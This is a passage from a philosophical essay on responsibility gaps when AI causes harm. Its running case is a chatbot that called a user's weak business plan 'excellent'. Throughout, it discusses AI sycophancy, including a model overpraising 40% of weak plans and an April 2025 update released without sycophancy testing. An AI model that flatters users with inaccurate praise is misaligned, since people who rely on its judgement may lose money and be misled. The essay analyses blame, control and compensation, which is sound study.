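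Whether such an absence matters depends on what people need responsibility for. One worry is that the public expects the law to punish wrongdoers and will lose trust in it if nobody can be punished when a robot harms someone. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) reports Königs's answer that sanctions can satisfy the public's desire for justice even if they are meant only to influence future conduct and not as payback. Such sanctions may work for the public, but they do less for Mara, because fining the developer so that it tests its next model doesn't give her an explanation for the reply she received.

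Gogoshin also assumes that gaps arise, but she doubts that AI has created a new problem or worsened an old one. She reviews the purposes philosophers assign to blame, including deterrence, protest and teaching people to notice moral reasons. She thinks AI doesn't threaten the worthwhile ones, and that the people behind AI and their agendas deserve more attention than its opacity. This is sensible advice for flattery, because blame can improve how a developer tests its models only if it reaches people who can change the tests, and such people exist even when nobody intended the flattery.

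Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some gaps are welcome. This has some appeal when a hospital has one bed and two dying patients, because letting a machine choose might spare a doctor years of feeling haunted by the decision. The careful developer also faced a hard choice, between praising some weak plans and discouraging more good ones. But its staff made that choice themselves when they decided how harsh the model should be, so the machine didn't spare them from it.

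### Gaps in control

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real problem is risk. An autonomous machine should carry no more risk than is morally acceptable, and one that carries more has what they call a control gap.

Suppose people could agree that a chatbot reviewing business plans may overpraise at most 3% of weak ones. A model that overpraises 40% of them would then have a control gap on the day of its release, before Mara uses it and regardless of who is at fault. An inspector could find the gap by running a few hundred test plans, without a theory of blame. This is an advantage over waiting for a disaster and then looking for a culprit.

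The proposal doesn't replace questions about responsibility. If nobody could yet have known that models flatter, a model might have a large control gap without anyone being at fault. A developer that never tests its model is careless even if the model's rate happens to be 2%. Somebody also has to choose the 3% figure, and those who gain from a lenient one are mostly not the people who lose their savings because of it.

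Veluwenkamp later argued, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), that the current concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating knowledge from control is useful in practice. If Mara can't find out who cancelled a test, she needs the company's records, whereas a model that nobody can keep from flattering users needs more work or a narrower use.

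### When a committee decides

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) summarises a 2018 result by the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about group decisions that leave nobody responsible. It covers procedures like the one Asha, Ben and Chloe used, in which several people judge an option on several grounds and a rule turns their judgements into a decision. Responsibility is fragmented, roughly, when different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. Braham and van Hees proved that if such a procedure leaves no responsibility gaps and doesn't fragment responsibility, it is a dictatorship, in which one person determines the outcome.

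Whether gaps exist depends partly on what makes someone responsible. On a strict test, a voter is responsible only if she could have guaranteed that the bad outcome wouldn't happen. Hardly any voter can guarantee anything, so there would be gaps almost everywhere under this test. Braham and van Hees use a weaker test, based on whether she failed to take the action that would have been most effective in preventing the outcome. The result therefore shows more than that single votes rarely decide the outcome. But it applies only to procedures of this kind, and it concerns the gaps a procedure could allow, so a company might use a committee for years without one appearing.

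A company that wants a guarantee against both gaps and fragments would have to let one person, such as its head of product, decide every release. Everyone would then know whom to ask. But reviewers who doubted a model could no longer block its release, and the head of product might still be blameless for a bad release if the test reports misled her. For most companies, some fragmentation is worth accepting. One manager can answer for the tests and another for the decision to release, while the company answers to Mara for both, so she needn't be concerned with how it divides the work.

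Jiang and Naumov take another approach, which is to look for someone who is responsible for the gap itself. They use the strict test and an example with two factories on a river. It takes 15 kg of a pollutant to kill the fish, and each factory has 20 kg. If both decide at the same moment and both dump their waste, neither counts as responsible, because neither could have guaranteed that the fish would live. (This is a strange verdict about two factories that both poisoned a river, and it suggests that the strict test is too demanding for blame.)

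Now suppose factory A decides first and factory B sees what A has done. The possible results are as follows.

| Factory A | Factory B | Responsible for the dead fish | Responsible for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | No fish die | There is no gap |
| Holds back | Dumps | B | There is no gap |
| Dumps | Holds back | Nobody | A |
| Dumps | Dumps | Nobody | A |

If A had held back, B would have been responsible for any deaths. Jiang and Naumov call A's position second-order responsibility. With more factories, there can also be a gap at the second level, and somebody may then be responsible for that gap. Jiang and Naumov prove that if agents each act once, in a fixed order and knowing the earlier choices, the search for someone responsible never needs more levels than there are agents.

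Their everyday example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned it to a committee member who ignored it, the committee member is responsible. If the chair never assigned it, the chair is responsible for its having no reviewer. OpenAI's April 2025 update looks similar, since apparently nobody had the job of making sure that someone tested it for sycophancy. Each engineer may have a fair defence in saying that this was nobody's job, but that fact counts against whoever should have assigned it.

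### Which gaps unintended flattery leaves

The definition gives different answers for blame, answerability and repair, and they also depend on what the companies knew and did.

| | Nobody knew that models flatter | The companies knew but didn't test | The companies knew and took every reasonable precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | Nobody deserves any, so there is no gap | The companies deserve it | Nobody deserves any, so there is no gap |
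| Answerability | The companies can answer, but can explain little | The companies must answer | The companies must answer |
| Repair | Possible gap | The companies owe it | Possible gap |

Flattery is now a known risk, so the first column no longer applies. A developer that fails to test for it is careless, and the complexity of its model does not create a responsibility gap. If the company is at fault but none of its staff are, the company can still be blamed.

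Answerability is less clear, because a company can tell Mara how it trained and tested the model but may not be able to say why the model wrote "excellent" to her. Matthias pointed out that we can't read what a neural network has learned like a list of rules, and have to infer it from how the network behaves. Researchers now understand somewhat more of what happens inside models, but not enough to explain the review of a business plan. The company can still test whether the model wrote "excellent" because Mara said the plan was hers, and telling her the result would answer most of what she wants to know.

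Sometimes nobody is left to answer for a chatbot's flattery, because the developer has dissolved or an anonymous hobbyist put the chatbot online and disappeared. This is usually not a responsibility gap, because somebody had a duty and escaped it, like a driver who hits a parked car and speeds off.

The best candidate for a real gap is responsibility for repairing the harm when the companies were careful. In that case nobody wronged Mara, so nobody owes her redress for a wrong. Millions of people gain from a cheap adviser, though, while the few it badly misleads bear nearly all of the harm. If it is unfair to leave the loss with them, somebody should share it, but nobody in particular has that duty until people set up an arrangement. This would meet both conditions in the definition. The gap is not specific to AI, since a good vaccine that injures one patient in a million creates the same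 gap.

### Taking responsibility without fault

Someone can fill a responsibility gap by choosing to take responsibility. Gogoshin discusses the philosopher Elinor Mason, who thinks people can do this for things they did without full control, such as acting on a bias they didn't know they had. Mason doesn't regard it as a duty. She thinks people have reason to take responsibility insofar as they value a good relationship with whomever they have hurt, and that they can do so only for actions that are genuinely their own.

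These limits make the idea hard to apply to chatbots. Mara and the developer aren't friends, and using the word "excellent" was not an engineer's own action. But the company did release the model and may value its customers' trust. It could say "We put this in front of you, and we will deal with what came of it" without pretending to have been careless.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous robot does. This partly answers Sparrow's worry that it would be unfair to hold the commanding officer responsible, because this person has volunteered. A deployer could similarly name a director who promises to answer every serious complaint about the chatbot's reviews and has the budget to settle them.

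Accepting responsibility in this way can give the director duties to explain and to pay, but it can't make the director guilty, just as offering to serve a murderer's sentence doesn't make an innocent man a murderer. The director also needs real power over the product. A junior employee who is given the title but can't delay a release can only absorb complaints.

### Correcting a wrong and covering a loss

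People who have wronged someone usually have a corrective duty, a duty to make up for it. This duty is distinct from paying for the damage. A rich company could easily send Mara £30,000, change nothing and go on treating users' losses as a running cost. A hobbyist who carelessly misled her may be unable to pay, but he can admit his fault, take the chatbot down and help her rework the plan. He would then have done more than the company to correct how he treated her, even though she would still be £30,000 short.

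If a company was careful and its AI flatters users anyway, corrective duties can't fill the responsibility gap, because there is no wrong to correct. The remaining question is how to share the loss. Matthias mentions the usual answers, taxation and insurance, in a footnote. Both already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

A fund like the one the careful developer could set up would work in the same way. But if several companies share it, its design affects how hard they try to prevent flattery. Suppose two developers each receive 50,000 weak plans a year. The first overpraises 2% of them and the second 10%, and one in a hundred of the people they mislead loses £30,000.

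| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Weak plans overpraised | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Users who lose £30,000 | 10 | 50 |
| Total losses | £300,000 | £1,500,000 |
| Payment if both pay the same | £900,000 | £900,000 |
| Payment in proportion to overpraise | £300,000 | £1,500,000 |

If both developers pay the same amount into the fund, the careful one subsidises the other by £600,000 and has less reason to stay careful. Setting each payment in proportion to how much the developer's AI overpraises users would avoid this, although someone independent would have to measure it. The fund would also need to check that a claimant relied on the praise. It should cover only losses for which nobody owes compensation, or recover its money from careless companies, so that they can't avoid complaints by paying into it.

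### What money leaves out

Even if the fund pays Mara in full, she may still not understand what happened to her. She doesn't know whether she is a poor judge of business or an ordinary one whom a machine misled, or whether she should trust her next idea. Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) treat this inability to make sense of what happened as a harm in itself. It can occur without a responsibility gap, since Mara might know which company was careless and still be baffled by the chatbot's reply. Nor does a lack of anyone responsible always cause it, since most people can understand a flood that was nobody's fault. An explanation helps Mara only if she can use it, so a page about reward models would probably do less for her than seeing the harsh review the chatbot gives when she says that a stranger wrote the plan.

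Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, identifies a loss that would remain even if an AI system never made a mistake. She discusses judges, doctors and others who already have duties to the people they decide about. A defendant facing life in prison deserves a judge who appreciates what the sentence means for this particular person and takes responsibility for imposing it. If the judge merely reads out a machine's answer, nobody bears what she calls the moral weight of the decision. The defendant then does not receive recognition respect, the respect that people are due simply as moral agents. Susienka distinguishes this from a responsibility gap, because everyone knows that the decision was the judge's responsibility and that the judge did not take it on.

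She goes too far when she says that we learn nothing about an individual case from probabilities. A patient learns something when her doctor says that nine in ten people with her symptoms recover. But the main point doesn't depend on that claim. The doctor still has to decide whether to act on that figure for this patient, and the patient can reasonably want somebody to have thought about it.

Mara's original case is different because she, not the chatbot, made the decision to resign, and no one at either company was related to her as a judge is to a defendant. Susienka's complaint would apply if Mara had taken her plan to an adviser at a public job centre, who pasted it into the chatbot and just read out its answer, "excellent". Even if the plan had been excellent, she could object that the person whose job was to advise her had never considered what giving up her salary would mean for her.
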